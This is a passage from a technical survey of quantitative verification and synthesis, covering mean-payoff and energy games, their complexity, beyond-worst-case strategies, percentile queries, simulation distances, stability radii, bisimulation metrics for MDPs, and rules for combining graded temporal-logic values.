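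They prefer to express these wishes as payoffs. Take one client and the requirement G(r → (g ∨ X g)), under which each request r must get a grant g now or at the next step. The table gives the lowest mean payoff of three arbiters over all sequences of requests, for two possible rewards:

| Arbiter | 1 for each step without a grant | 1 for each step without an unnecessary grant |
|---|---|---|
| Always grants | 0 | 0 |
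| Grants as soon as there is a request | 0 | 1 |
| Waits one step if it can | 1/2 | 1 |

The reward for avoiding all grants favours the slow arbiter, because this arbiter gives a grant only at every other step when requests never stop. The reward for avoiding unnecessary grants penalises only the arbiter that ignores requests. The sum of the two rewards also puts the slow arbiter first.

The difference between the rewards matters even more if the requirement is only G(r → F g), which says that each request eventually gets a grant. An arbiter that gives a grant every k steps then receives 1 − 1/k under the first reward, so its best policy is to make grants ever rarer, as in the ward example. Bloem and colleagues conclude that it may not be useful to ask for something to happen as rarely as possible when it must also happen infinitely often. They suggest penalising only unnecessary grants,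 so that a grant that answers a request carries no penalty and delaying it brings no gain.

But this reward does not penalise delay either, so an arbiter can make its clients wait longer and longer and still earn 1. The designer also needs a reward for speed, such as 1 for every step that leaves no request waiting.

Bloem and colleagues combine several rewards into vectors of averages, which they compare in lexicographic order. The second entries matter only if the first are equal. Suppose two clients both make a request at every other step. If the arbiter serves client 1 first, the speed rewards average (1, 1/2), and if it serves client 2 first, they average (1/2, 1). The entries add up to 3/2 in both cases, but (1, 1/2) ranks higher in the lexicographic order. Under this order, no gain for client 2 can make up for any loss for client 1.

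An algorithm for ordinary mean-payoff games can handle two rewards r₁ and r₂ in this order by maximising

(n²R + 1) · r₁ + r₂,

where R is the largest value of r₂. This is a weighted sum, and weighted sums normally allow compensation. Here the weight is large enough to prevent it. Optimal strategies need no memory, so only cycles of at most n steps matter. If two such cycles have different averages for r₁, the averages differ by at least 1/n², and the weight turns this into more than r₂ can make up. For ten vertices and rewards of 0 or 1, the weight is 101. A larger game needs a larger weight, so a designer cannot choose it once and for all.

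When the Boolean requirement is a safety property, an optimal finite-state implementation always exists. With requirements such as G(r → F g), an optimal implementation may need infinite memory, but Bloem and colleagues can still construct a finite-state implementation within any chosen ε of the optimum.

### How hard the games are to solve

For each of these objectives, the problem of deciding whether the system can win (or secure a given value) is in NP ∩ coNP, which means that both a yes and a no have short proofs that a computer can check quickly:

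| Objective | Memory the system may need | Memory the opponent may need |
|---|---|---|
| Energy | none | none |
| Mean payoff, including lexicographic | none | none |
| Energy parity | up to n · d · W | none |
| Mean-payoff parity | infinite | none |

The system's winning strategy in an energy parity game may be exponentially large, so one can prove that the system wins by listing the memoryless strategies that make up the winning one. Chatterjee and Doyen derived the result for mean-payoff parity games from this, and *Measuring Permissiveness in Parity Games* (2011) gives a direct proof.

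Whether a polynomial-time algorithm exists is a long-standing open problem, even for plain mean-payoff games. According to *Fast Algorithms for Energy Games in Special Cases* (2023), the fastest pseudo-polynomial algorithm is Comin and Rizzi's, which takes O(mn²W) time, where m is the number of edges. Randomised algorithms can run in subexponential time that does not depend on W. In March 2026, Ohlmann wrote in *A symmetric recursive algorithm for mean-payoff games* that no deterministic subexponential algorithm was known. He proposed his new algorithm as a candidate but did not prove a subexponential bound for it.

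Deterministic quasi-polynomial algorithms for parity games have existed since 2017. Their running time is slightly more than polynomial, with an exponent that grows like a power of log n. But *The complexity of mean payoff games using universal graphs* (2018) proves that separating automata, the technique behind the first three of these algorithms, cannot give a quasi-polynomial algorithm for mean-payoff games.

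Dorfman and Zwick (2026), in *Strategy recovery for Mean-Payoff Games is as hard as solving them*, show that even if we know the value of every vertex, finding optimal strategies is as hard, up to polynomial factors, as solving the game from scratch. This remains true if we also know an optimal strategy for one player and need one only for the other. A best reply to the known strategy is easy to compute, but it may do badly against other strategies. With discounted payoffs, by contrast, we can compute optimal strategies from the values in linear time.

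These worst cases seem to be rare in practice. Strategy iteration, which repeatedly improves a strategy until it can't be improved further, usually finishes quickly, although it can take exponential time. Two papers from October 2026 help explain why by studying the effect of small random changes to the weights. Loff and Skomra (2026), in *Smoothed analysis of policy iteration and value iteration*, extend their earlier polynomial bound for a variant of strategy iteration from a restricted class of graphs to all graphs. *Algorithms with Smoothed Polynomial-Time Complexity for Deterministic Discounted-sum and Mean-payoff Games* (2026) also covers all graphs and proves that the expected running time is polynomial.

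Adding a parity condition makes the known algorithms slower. The original algorithm by Chatterjee, Henzinger and Jurdziński solves up to about nᵈ ordinary parity and mean-payoff games. *Faster Algorithms for Mean-Payoff Parity Games* (2017) reduces the total time to O(nᵈ⁻¹mW), which is still exponential in the number of priorities. Daviaud, Jurdziński and Lazić replaced the exponential factor with a quasi-polynomial one in *A pseudo-quasi-polynomial algorithm for solving mean-payoff parity games* (2018), though the running time still depends on the size of the weights. These improvements also apply to energy parity games, because the two problems are equivalent up to polynomial factors. *Simple Stochastic Games with Almost-Sure Energy-Parity Objectives are in NP and coNP* (2021) proves that when some moves are random, deciding whether the system can win an energy parity game with probability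 1 is still in NP and coNP.

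## Guaranteed floors with good expected value

A system that treats its environment as an opponent may have to give up actions that nearly always go well. Randour (2016), in *Reconciling Rationality and Stochasticity*, describes a robot lawnmower that, in sunny weather, can mow slowly in 10 time units or fast in 2. But the noise of fast mowing may wake a cat, whose attack stops the work and leads to repairs that take 40 units. The lawnmower must mow infinitely often and the opponent can wake the cat every time, so Randour's controller never mows fast. If the cat rarely woke up, fast mowing would save a lot of time on average.

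A strategy with the best expected value has the opposite weakness, because it may do terribly in rare cases. Bruyère, Filiot and colleagues (2013), in *Meet Your Expectations With Guarantees*, ask for both kinds of guarantee at once. Their beyond worst-case synthesis problem is to find one finite-memory strategy such that

- every play has a value above a floor μ, whatever the environment does, and
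- the expected value against a given random model of the environment is above ν.

The problem is interesting only if ν > μ, since otherwise the first condition implies the second. In mean-payoff parity games, by contrast, the environment is an opponent for both the requirement and the payoff.

### A commute with a deadline

Suppose an employee must reach work within 60 minutes and wants a short journey on average. Lower values are better, so the floor becomes a deadline. The car takes 21, 31 or 71 minutes, with probabilities 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1, and the bicycle always takes 45. The train is on time with probability 0.9, and the journey then takes 37 minutes. If the train is late, it arrives after each further three-minute wait with probability 0.9.

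| Strategy | Average (minutes) | Longest possible | Probability of at most 40 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 33 | 71 | 0.9 |
| Bicycle | 45 | 45 | 0 |
| Train, however long the wait | 37.3 | no limit | 0.99 |
| Train, but bicycle after three delays in a row | 37.3 | 58 | 0.99 |

The car is fastest on average but misses the deadline one day in ten. The bicycle always meets the deadline but is slow. The last strategy, from *Variations on the Stochastic Shortest Path Problem*, also always meets the deadline and is almost eight minutes faster on average than the bicycle. The employee so rarely has to go home for the bicycle that doing so adds less than a second to the train's average time. The strategy could not start with the car instead, because in this model the employee cannot turn back from a traffic jam.

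The algorithm that finds this strategy has three steps:

1. Add the number of minutes spent so far to the state.
2. Delete every action that might lead to a state from which the employee can no longer guarantee to arrive in time. Repeat this until there is nothing left to delete.
3. Minimise the expected time using only the remaining actions.

The second step deletes the car, because its longest possible journey is 71 minutes and the deadline is 60. It also deletes a further wait at the station if that would raise the longest possible journey from 58 to 61 minutes. With a deadline of 71 minutes, the car would remain and the average would fall to 33 minutes.

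Finding a strategy with the best worst case takes polynomial time, as does finding one with the best average, and neither strategy needs memory. The combined problem is NP-hard. The algorithm's first step creates a copy of every state for each possible number of minutes, so the algorithm takes pseudo-polynomial time and the strategy may need pseudo-polynomial memory.

### Repairing a long-run average

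With mean payoff, a strategy can later make up for a bad stretch. In an example adapted from Bruyère and colleagues, a robot repeatedly chooses between two kinds of round, each two steps long. A safe round earns 1 at each step. A risky round earns 0 at the first step and, with equal probability, either 9 or −1 at the second. The floor requires the long-run average to be above 0.

Safe rounds alone give an average of 1. Risky rounds alone have an expected average of 2, but the average is −1/2 if the environment chooses −1 every time. Bruyère and colleagues combine the two strategies:

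1. Play the strategy with the best expected value for K steps and add up the payoffs.
2. If the total is positive, start again. Otherwise, play the best worst-case strategy for L steps, where L is large enough to make the total positive, and then start again.

With K = L = 2, the robot plays a safe round after every risky round that ends in −1. The environment can then hold the average down to (0 − 1 + 1 + 1)/4 = 1/4, but not lower, and the expected average is 5/3. Longer periods bring the expected average closer to 2:

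| Risky rounds per period | Probability of a repair | Safe rounds in a repair | Lowest possible average | Expected average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/4 | 1.667 |
| 5 | 1/32 | 3 | 1/16 | 1.982 |
| 9 | 1/512 | 5 | 1/28 | 1.999 |

If no weight exceeds W in absolute value, K steps can lose at most KW, so the time needed for a repair grows only linearly with K. For large K, the probability of needing a repair falls exponentially with K, because the average weight over many steps is very unlikely to be far from its expected value. The share of time spent on repairs therefore approaches zero as K grows.

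This argument works only if the robot checks the total before playing the safe rounds. If it played them after every period, even when it had lost nothing, they would take up at least a third of its time, and its expected average would stay below 5/3.

As periods get longer, however, the lowest possible average falls towards the floor, and the robot can lose more before it starts a repair. The expected average does not reflect either effect. If the payoffs are changes to a battery's charge, a robot with nine risky rounds per period needs an initial credit of 9, while one with a single risky round needs only 1. A designer who wants a better guaranteed average can raise the floor. For any floor below 1, the robot can still get arbitrarily close to an expected average of 2, though its repairs take longer.

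If the random model is exactly right, a robot that plays only risky rounds averages 2 with probability 1. Some traces fall below the floor, but their total probability is 0. The repairs are therefore useful only if the environment may behave differently from the model. In the commuting example, the deadline matters even if the model is right, because the car misses it with probability 0.1.

### Larger games and infinite memory

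In a larger game, the long-run average depends on the end component in which the play finally stays. Some components have a high expected average but let the environment push the actual average down to the floor or below. A finite-memory strategy cannot stay in such a component forever. The algorithm of Bruyère and colleagues therefore

1. deletes the states from which the system cannot guarantee the floor,
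2. finds the components in which it can guarantee the floor against all moves that have positive probability in the model, and
3. computes the best expected average that the system can get by reaching these components.

The environment may also make a move that has probability 0 in the model. The strategy then switches permanently to one that guarantees the floor against every possible move. This switch does not affect the expected value, because events with probability 0 contribute nothing to it.

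| | Worst case alone | Expected value alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean payoff | NP ∩ coNP | polynomial time | NP ∩ coNP |
| Shortest path | polynomial time | polynomial time | pseudo-polynomial time, NP-hard |
| Memory | none | none | pseudo-polynomial |

For mean payoff, adding the expected-value requirement leaves the problem in the same complexity class as the worst case alone. The robot sometimes needs memory. For example, if a risky round can lose X and a safe round gains 2, it has to count about X/2 safe rounds.

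There may be no best finite-memory strategy, because a longer period can always bring the expected average closer to 2. With infinite memory, the robot can reach exactly 2 by making its periods longer and longer.

Infinite memory can also let the system stay in a component that a finite-memory strategy would have to leave. In another example from Bruyère and colleagues, the floor is −3/2. The system can play two-step rounds that win 4 with probability 0.9 and lose 4 with probability 0.1, or it can leave for good and get −1 at every step. If the environment makes it lose every round, it averages −2 per step, which is below the floor, so a finite-memory strategy must eventually leave and has an expected average of −1.

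A strategy with an unlimited counter can instead stay for as long as its total is positive. It leaves if it loses the first round, which has probability 0.1, or if it wins that round and its total later returns to 0, which has probability 0.9 · 1/9 = 0.1. With the remaining probability of 0.8, it stays forever and has an average of 8/5. Its expected average is therefore 0.8 · 8/5 − 0.2 = 1.08. (The paper gives the probability of leaving as 1/9, which overlooks a loss in the first round, but its conclusion that infinite memory helps still holds.)

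### A Boolean requirement as the floor

The floor can also be a Boolean requirement. In 2016, Almagor, Kupferman and Velner studied strategies that satisfy such a requirement whatever the environment does and minimise the expected cost in a random environment.

Suppose a robot must get upstairs. Each attempt to use the lift costs 1 and succeeds with probability 1/2, while the stairs cost 10 and always work. If the robot keeps trying the lift, it arrives with probability 1 at an expected cost of 2. But there is a trace on which the lift never works, so this strategy does not guarantee arrival. If the robot takes the stairs after n failed attempts, it always arrives, and its expected cost is 2 + 8/2ⁿ. Increasing n always lowers the expected cost, so there is no best strategy among those that guarantee arrival. It also raises the highest possible cost, n + 10, without limit. A designer who cares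 about the highest possible cost has to set a separate limit on it, like the deadline in the commuting example.

### Percentile queries

Many requirements can tolerate occasional failures. A percentile query sets several thresholds and, for each, the minimum probability with which a trace must meet it. In an example from *Variations on the Stochastic Shortest Path Problem*, a commuter wants two things:

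- The journey takes at most 40 minutes with probability at least 0.8.
- It costs at most 10 dollars with probability at least 0.5.

A taxi takes 10 minutes with probability 0.99 but costs too much. Trying the bus takes 30 minutes and costs 3 dollars, and it gets the commuter to work with probability 0.7 and back home otherwise. Trying the bus once and then taking a taxi if that fails meets both conditions, because the journey takes at most 40 minutes with probability 0.997 and costs 3 dollars with probability 0.7.

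This strategy needs memory because its choice depends on whether the commuter has already tried the bus. A strategy without memory can choose at random each time the commuter is at home, taking the bus with probability 3/5 and the taxi with probability 2/5. It meets the time limit with probability at least 0.816 and the cost limit with probability about 0.51. In general, percentile queries may require both memory and randomness.

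Each threshold applies separately, so the two conditions guarantee only that 30 per cent of journeys are both fast and cheap. They also put no limit on how long or expensive the other journeys can be, whereas a floor applies to every journey.

For path lengths and costs, the known algorithm takes exponential time in general and pseudo-polynomial time if there is one measure and one target. With several measures, the problem becomes undecidable if weights can be both positive and negative. Percentile queries can also use the other value functions, including mean payoff and discounted sums, but Bertrand and colleagues note that for discounted sums they are at least as hard as the target discounted-sum problem.

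In *Optimal Constrained sc-LTL Planning in MDPs via Switching Policies*, Xuan and Wang (2026) maximise the probability of satisfying one temporal formula, the objective φ, while keeping the probability of satisfying another, the constraint ψ, at or above a threshold τ. Both formulas are co-safe, so every trace that satisfies one of them has a finite prefix that guarantees its satisfaction.

In one example, a fair coin determines where the agent starts. From the first starting point, it can satisfy both formulas by satisfying ψ before turning to φ. From the second, it can satisfy only one. With τ = 0.9, it must choose ψ there with probability 0.8, which gives φ a total probability of 0.5 + 0.5 · 0.2 = 0.6.

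Maximising the probability of φ ∧ ψ would not be enough. That probability is at most 0.5 whatever the agent does at the second starting point, so the agent could always choose φ there and satisfy ψ only half the time.

Xuan and Wang prove that an optimal policy needs only three modes. It starts with a mixture that balances the two formulas, and once it has satisfied one of them, it pursues only the other. They add the states of an automaton for each formula to the MDP, then compute the policy by linear programming.

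### When the model is wrong

The floor holds only for behaviours that the model includes. The commuting model assumes that the bicycle always takes 45 minutes, so a puncture can make the employee miss the deadline even with the supposedly safe strategy. Adding punctures to the model would make the guarantee more realistic, but if a repair could take arbitrarily long, there might be no strategy that guarantees any deadline.

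The expected value also depends on the probabilities. If there is a train strike, the employee who tries the train first needs 58 minutes, compared with 45 by bicycle. The strategy still meets the deadline, but it is now slower than cycling, which it was meant to improve on.

One remedy is to require guarantees under several models. *Variations on the Stochastic Shortest Path Problem* considers a commute, with somewhat different numbers, on which there may be a train strike, a motorway accident, both or neither. The employee doesn't know in advance which it will be, but wants to arrive with probability at least 0.95

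- within 40 minutes if there is no strike,
- within 50 minutes if there is only a strike, and
- within 75 minutes if there are both.

One strategy meets all these requirements. The employee waits for the train at most twice, then runs home and takes the car, and leaves the motorway for a longer road only after failing twice to make progress. The strategy succeeds with probability at least 0.99 if there is no strike, and at least 0.97 if a strike is the only disruption.

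This is a special case of a partially observable MDP, in which the controller cannot see the whole state. To guarantee a floor, the controller must choose only actions that are safe in every state consistent with its observations. Many problems that are undecidable for partially observable MDPs in general become decidable when the only unknown is which of finitely many models applies. For discounted sums, Bertrand and colleagues note that optimising the expected value under a guarantee in a partially observable MDP is also at least as hard as the target discounted-sum problem.

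## Distances between a specification and an implementation

We can measure how far a whole system is from its specification instead of grading the system trace by trace. Both are then transition systems, which are finite graphs whose edges have labels and whose infinite paths yield traces. An implementation is correct if it can produce only traces that the specification allows.

### Simulation with a price for cheating

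We can treat simulation, the step-by-step comparison mentioned earlier, as a game between two players. The first player follows an edge in the implementation, and the second must follow an edge with the same label in the specification. The specification simulates the implementation if the second player can keep matching the first player's moves forever, whatever they are.

*Simulation Distances* (Černý, Henzinger and Radhakrishna, 2012) defines a game in which the player for the specification may match a move of the implementation with an edge that has a different label, for a penalty of 1. The implementation's player tries to maximise the total penalty, which the specification's player tries to minimise. The value of the game is either the long-run average of the penalties or their discounted sum multiplied by 1 − λ, where λ is the discount factor, so it lies between 0 and 1.

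In their main example, with the labels read as dry and wet floor, the specification allows at most two wet positions in a row. Its states 0, 1 and 2 count the latest wet positions. In states 0 and 1, the floor may be dry or wet, but state 2 has only a dry edge, which leads back to 0. Suppose the robot repeats three wet positions and one dry one:

| Robot | Edge of the specification | Price |
|---|---|---|
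| wet | wet, from 0 to 1 | 0 |
| wet | wet, from 1 to 2 | 0 |
| wet | dry, from 2 to 0 | 1 |
| dry | dry, from 0 to 0 | 0 |

The average is 1/4, and the specification cannot do better because three wet positions in a row always require one cheat. A robot that is always on wet floor has distance 1/3. A robot that repeats four wet positions and one dry one has distance only 1/5, although its wet stretches are longer than the first robot's. It also forces one cheat per cycle, but its cycle has five steps instead of the first robot's four.

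We can compare the robot's three original traces with the specification G ¬w by treating each trace as a system whose only behaviour is that trace. Matching a trace then requires cheating at exactly its wet positions, so the distances rank the traces as the earlier wet-floor scores did. The average gives A a distance of 0 although A is incorrect, and discounting puts C closer to the specification than A.

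### Correctness, coverage and robustness

The distance described so far is the correctness distance. Černý and colleagues define two more:

- **Coverage** swaps the roles. The implementation has to follow the specification and pays for cheating, so the distance is high if it leaves much of the allowed behaviour unused.
- **Robustness** measures how often a fault would be dangerous. A fault changes the label of a step but not the state it leads to. Before each step, the specification decides whether to permit a fault, and it pays 1 if it forbids one. It must still be able to match every step.

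For the specification "at most two wet positions in a row", the averages are:

| Implementation | Correctness | Coverage | Robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always dry | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| At most one wet position in a row | 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| At most two wet positions in a row | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Always wet | 1/3 | 1 | 1 |

Lower values are better in every column. The robot that is always dry can survive faults at two steps out of three, so the specification needs to forbid faults only at every third step. The third robot uses all the freedom the specification gives it, so it cannot survive any faults. An incorrect implementation always gets a robustness distance of 1.

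Černý and colleagues tested the robustness distance on codes that protect messages against flipped bits. The distance was 1 for a system without error correction, 6/7 for the Hamming(7,4) code, which tolerates one flip in seven bits, and 2/3 for a system that sends every bit three times. In each case, the distance is 1 minus the known error tolerance.

### Refining a system in steps

Engineers often turn a specification S into a design D and then into code C. The correctness distance satisfies the triangle inequality

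d(C, S) ≤ d(C, D) + d(D, S),

so they can check the two steps separately. If the code forces the design to cheat at 5 per cent of steps, and the design forces the specification to cheat at 10 per cent, the distance from the code to the specification is at most 0.15.

To prove this, we let S follow C through an imaginary copy of D. When C takes an edge, we use a best strategy for D to choose an edge in response, then a best strategy for S to respond to the actual label of D's edge. If S's label differs from C's, then D's label differs from at least one of them, so S incurs a penalty only when at least one of the two strategies does. Long-run averages defined with a liminf are not always additive, but finite-memory strategies are enough here, and under them the penalties eventually repeat.

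Every system also has correctness distance 0 from itself. A distance with these two properties is called a directed metric, because it need not be symmetric. For example, the robot that is always dry has distance 0 from the specification above, but the specification has distance 2/3 from the robot. *Oriented Metrics for Bottom-Up Enumerative Synthesis* (2025) also uses distances that satisfy the triangle inequality but need not be symmetric, to compare candidate programs with the function they should compute.

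A designer can also refine a system by replacing one component at a time. Černý and colleagues prove that when two components take turns, the distance between the combined systems is at most the average of the component distances, weighted by how often each component moves. If a new component is at distance 0.15 from its specification and takes a third of the steps, and the other component is unchanged, the whole system is at distance at most 0.05.

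They state that when components move together and always take edges with the same label, the distance is at most the sum of the component distances, but this can fail under their definitions. Suppose one specification requires a delivery at least every ten positions, and another requires a lamp to be on from the first delivery onwards. A robot that never delivers and keeps its lamp off has distance 1/10 from the first and 0 from the second, so the sum is 1/10. The combined specification has to take a delivery edge within ten steps, and all its later edges require the lamp, so it must cheat at every step from then on, which makes the distance 1. The bound holds if each component may cheat separately, so that one can take a delivery edge while the other does not.

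For large systems, we can bound the correctness distance by merging states into groups. An existential abstraction keeps an edge between two groups if some pair of their states has one, and a universal abstraction keeps it only if all pairs do. Using the existential abstraction of the implementation and the universal abstraction of the specification gives an upper bound on the distance. Swapping the two abstractions gives a lower bound.

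### What step-by-step matching costs

We could instead measure how far each trace of the implementation is from the closest trace of the specification, and take the largest distance. This means finding the highest value an automaton assigns to any trace, where a trace's value is the lowest value among its runs. Such problems are undecidable in general for nondeterministic limit-average automata. The simulation game, by contrast, is a mean-payoff game on pairs of states, and Černý and colleagues can solve it in polynomial time because its weights are constants.

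However, the game can overestimate the distance, because the specification's player has to choose each edge without knowing what the implementation will do next. Suppose a robot repeatedly leaves its base and then delivers to either the east wing or the west wing. The specification allows exactly the same traces, but its graph has two edges for leaving the base, one leading to an east delivery and the other to a west delivery. Whichever edge the player takes, the robot can then deliver to the other wing. The player must then cheat at every second step, so the correctness distance is 1/2 even though the robot is correct.

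Making the specification deterministic solves the problem here, but not in every case, because a specification that cheats still has to choose an edge. Suppose the robot must announce "east" or "west" and then serve that wing forever. An implementation makes an unintelligible announcement and then serves one wing forever. Every trace has one wrong label, so the average distance between traces is 0. In the game, the specification has to choose a wing at the announcement, the implementation then serves the other wing, and the distance is 1.

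*Computing Branching Distances Using Quantitative Games* (2019) describes how to derive a simulation distance from any distance between traces. *A Generic Approach to Quantitative Verification* (2022) uses variants of the same game to obtain distances ranging from trace-based to bisimulation distances.

### Interfaces and conflicting specifications

A replacement for a component that receives inputs should accept at least the same inputs and produce no new outputs. In *Interface Simulation Distances*, Černý, Chmelík and colleagues (2012) therefore let the challenging player choose inputs from the specification and outputs from the implementation. They also let designers set a penalty for each kind of mismatch.

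Their specification for a message sender lets it retry any number of times after a failure. A sender that reports failure after one attempt has distance 1/4 from this specification, and one that reports failure after two has distance 1/6. In the worst case, both fail once per message, which takes the first sender four steps and the second six. When they add a model of a network that never fails twice in a row, the distances fall to 1/8 for the first sender and 0 for the second, which then always succeeds.

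Černý, Gopi and colleagues (2012), in *Synthesis from Incompatible Specifications*, use distances when no implementation can satisfy every requirement. In their example, two processes share a resource, and each has a specification that demands a grant as soon as it makes a request. If both make a request at once, one of them has to wait. The designer sets a price for a late grant and another for an unnecessary one. The table gives each arbiter's distances from the two specifications:

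| Arbiter | Late 1, unnecessary 10 | Late 2, unnecessary 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Always prefers process 1 | 0 and 1 | 0 and 2 |
| Alternates grants, even without requests | 10 and 10 | 1 and 1 |
| Alternates only if both make requests | 1/2 and 1/2 | 1 and 1 |

The synthesis algorithm minimises the larger of the two distances to within any chosen ε. With the first pair of penalties, the third arbiter is optimal. With the second pair, the other alternating arbiter is equally good. Deciding whether some implementation stays within given distances is coNP-complete when the number of specifications is fixed.

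If every mismatch counts as 1 and the two specifications are a positive distance apart, there is always an implementation closer to both than they are to each other. It alternates between the specifications, following each for a long time. Its distance from each is then at most slightly more than half the distance between them. The average doesn't reflect how long the system goes without following each specification.

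In a case study on error-correcting codes, the design depends on the penalties for extra bits and decoding errors. The system sends blocks of three bits over a network that flips at most one bit per block. Each extra transmitted bit adds a penalty of e, and errors in the three decoded bits add penalties of 4d, 2d and d. With e = 1 and d = 100, the algorithm produces a design that adds three check bits and always decodes correctly. With e = 100 and d = 1, the design adds no check bits. With e = d = 10, it sends the most important bit three times and leaves the other two unprotected.

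If the penalty for a mismatch can depend on earlier mismatches, the distance may violate the triangle inequality. Černý and colleagues show that the inequality holds for all systems exactly when the penalty rules satisfy a similar inequality on sequences of labels that eventually repeat, and that this condition can be checked in polynomial time.

### How much change a specification can tolerate

A system that meets its specification in a model may fail if the real environment behaves differently. In *From Model Checking to Model Measuring*, Henzinger and Otop (2013) define how far a model can change before it might violate the specification. Their stability radius is the largest ρ such that every model at distance less than ρ from the original still satisfies the specification. For a network protocol that works on a reliable channel, for example, the radius can measure how many lost packets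 the protocol tolerates.

The designer supplies a weighted automaton that gives weight 0 to traces of the original model and weights other traces by how far they depart from it. A model's distance is the supremum of the weights of its traces. To find the radius, we combine this automaton with one that accepts the traces violating the specification, and find the lowest weight of any accepted trace. This takes polynomial time in the size of the two automata, since it only requires finding a single lowest-weight path.

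Suppose the delivery robot should deliver at every fifth position, each missed delivery has weight 1, and we add up the weights. The specification requires a delivery in every 20 consecutive positions. The violation with the smallest sum is four missed deliveries in a row, so the radius is 4, and the robot can miss any three deliveries and still satisfy the specification. With a limit average instead of a sum, the radius is 0, because missing four deliveries once does not affect the average. With discounting, it is also 0, because the four misses can come so late that their total discounted weight is arbitrarily close to 0.

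If the model satisfies the specification, Henzinger and Otop convert the radius ρ into a grade of 1 − 2^(−ρ−1), which is about 0.97 here. If all the model's traces violate the specification, they use the radius of the violation, and the grade is at most 1/2. If only some traces satisfy it, the grade is exactly 1/2, whatever the proportion.

They also show that the robustness distance is a special case of their framework. Henzinger and Otop (2017), in *Model measuring for discrete and hybrid systems*, extend the framework to systems that combine discrete and continuous change. *Nested Weighted Automata* (2015) uses a richer kind of automaton for the distance, and its example concerns delayed packets instead of lost ones.

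### Bisimulation metrics for MDPs

In reinforcement learning, a similar distance compares two states of an MDP by their rewards instead of their labels. Ferns and co-authors introduced the bisimulation metric in 2004. It is the unique solution of

d(s, s′) = max over actions a of ( |r(s, a) − r(s′, a)| + λ · W(a) ),

where W(a) is the expected distance between the next states after action a. The two next states must have the right probabilities separately, but we may correlate them in whatever way makes W(a) smallest. *A Kernel Perspective on Behavioural Metrics for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) restates their main result, that the optimal values of two states differ by at most their distance:

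|V\*(s) − V\*(s′)| ≤ d(s, s′).

A learner can therefore merge states that are close together, with a bounded error. *A Generalized Bisimulation Metric of State Similarity between Markov Decision Processes* (2025) proves the same kind of bound for states of two different MDPs.

The bound can be very loose. Suppose a robot is in one of two corridors and cannot leave it. At each step it either earns 1 or bumps into the wall, which gives 0 in the first corridor and −10 in the second. With λ = 0.9, both corridors have the optimal value 10, but the distance between them is 10/(1 − 0.9) = 100, because the metric also counts an action that no optimal policy takes. A later variant compares states under one fixed policy, and the distance is 0 for the policy that never bumps into the wall.

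Without discounting, the equation may have many solutions. If two states have the same reward and each leads only back to itself, the equation for their distance d reduces to d = d. Zurek, Chen and Hanna (2026) solve this problem in *Game-Theoretic Foundations for Undiscounted Bisimulation Metrics* by defining the distance as the value of a game similar to the simulation game. A challenger picks one of the two states and an action there. A matcher answers with an action in the other state and decides how to correlate the next states. The challenger receives the difference in reward, and the game continues from the new pair. In the example, the rewards never differ, so the distance is 0.

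If the rewards keep differing forever, the undiscounted distance can be infinite, which makes the bound uninformative. Zurek and colleagues therefore also define directed versions, some of which remain finite if the agent can travel between all the states that matter in the long run. They prove that their metrics bound differences in total reward when the optimal totals are finite. For long-run average reward, the metrics bound how much better it is to start in one state than in another, provided every state has the same optimal average. In both settings, the metrics also bound the loss from planning with merged states.

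## Combination rules, discount factors and thresholds as choices

Distances between systems depend on the penalties the designer sets, and graded logics involve similar choices. For the robot's formula G ¬w ∧ F d, the specifier has to decide how "and" combines the two values, how quickly delay lowers them, and what score is good enough.

### Three properties that no "and" can combine

In ordinary logic, "and" is associative, so the grouping of the parts doesn't matter, and idempotent, so p ∧ p equals p. With graded values, a specifier may also want it to be strictly increasing, so that an improvement in either part always raises the value of the whole. No rule has all three properties. If one did, associativity and idempotence would give

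(x ∧ y) ∧ y = x ∧ (y ∧ y) = x ∧ y.

So combining x ∧ y with y gives the same result as combining x with y. A strictly increasing rule gives different results for different first arguments, so x ∧ y = x. The symmetric argument, starting from x ∧ (x ∧ y), gives x ∧ y = y. Any two values x and y would then be equal.

Three common rules each give up a different property:

| Rule | Associative | Idempotent | Strictly increasing |
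|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum | yes | yes | no |
| Average | no | yes | yes |
| Product | yes | no | yes, for positive values |

At λ = 0.9, discounted LTL gives traces A, B and C the values 0.19, 1 and 0.52 for G ¬w, and 0.66, 0.135 and 0.66 for F d. The rules combine them as follows:

| Rule | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum | 0.19 | 0.135 | 0.52 |
| Average | 0.42 | 0.57 | 0.59 |
| Product | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.34 |

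C comes first under every rule, but A is second under the minimum and B is second under the other two.

The missing properties matter when a specification states the same requirement twice, which can easily happen if several people write it. Under the product, G ¬w ∧ F d ∧ F d gives 0.08, 0.02 and 0.22, so A overtakes B. Under the average, the result depends on the brackets. G ¬w ∧ (F d ∧ F d) has the same values as G ¬w ∧ F d, but (G ¬w ∧ F d) ∧ F d gives deliveries three quarters of the weight, and A again overtakes B, by 0.54 to 0.35. Only the minimum gives the same values with and without the repetition, wherever the brackets are placed.

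### Masking and compensation

Changes to the better part don't affect the minimum. B scores 0.135 because its first delivery is late. It would still score 0.135 if the robot stood on wet floor at every position from 2 onwards, since G ¬w would then be worth 0.19. Similarly, A's first delivery could move from position 4 to position 15 without changing A's score. A robot learning from A's score would get no credit for faster deliveries until it got better at avoiding the wet floor.

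A change in either value changes the average, but a gain in one can offset a loss in the other. Suppose the robot on trace C takes a shortcut that moves its first delivery from position 4 to 2 and its first wet position from 7 to 5. The average rises from 0.59 to 0.61, while the minimum falls from 0.52 to 0.41 and the product falls slightly, from 0.34 to 0.33. In the extreme case, a robot that delivers at position 0 while standing on wet floor has the values 1 and 0. Its average is 0.5, higher than A's. Its product is 0 because one value is 0, however high the other is.

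Any continuous, strictly increasing rule allows some compensation. Raising y raises the value of the conjunction, and by continuity the value stays above its original level if x then falls by a small enough amount. The specifier can choose a rule under which the same gain in y offsets a smaller loss in x, as the product does here, but a rule that rises with every improvement and never allows compensation cannot be continuous.

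### Rules designed for learning

Varnai and Dimarogonas (2020), in *On Robustness Metrics for Learning STL Tasks*, look for a combination rule that makes learning easier. They use the margins of signal temporal logic, which are negative when a requirement fails. Their condition, which they call shadow-lifting, is weaker than strict increase. When all parts of a conjunction have the same nonzero margin, raising any one of them must raise the conjunction's margin, with a positive partial derivative with respect to each part.

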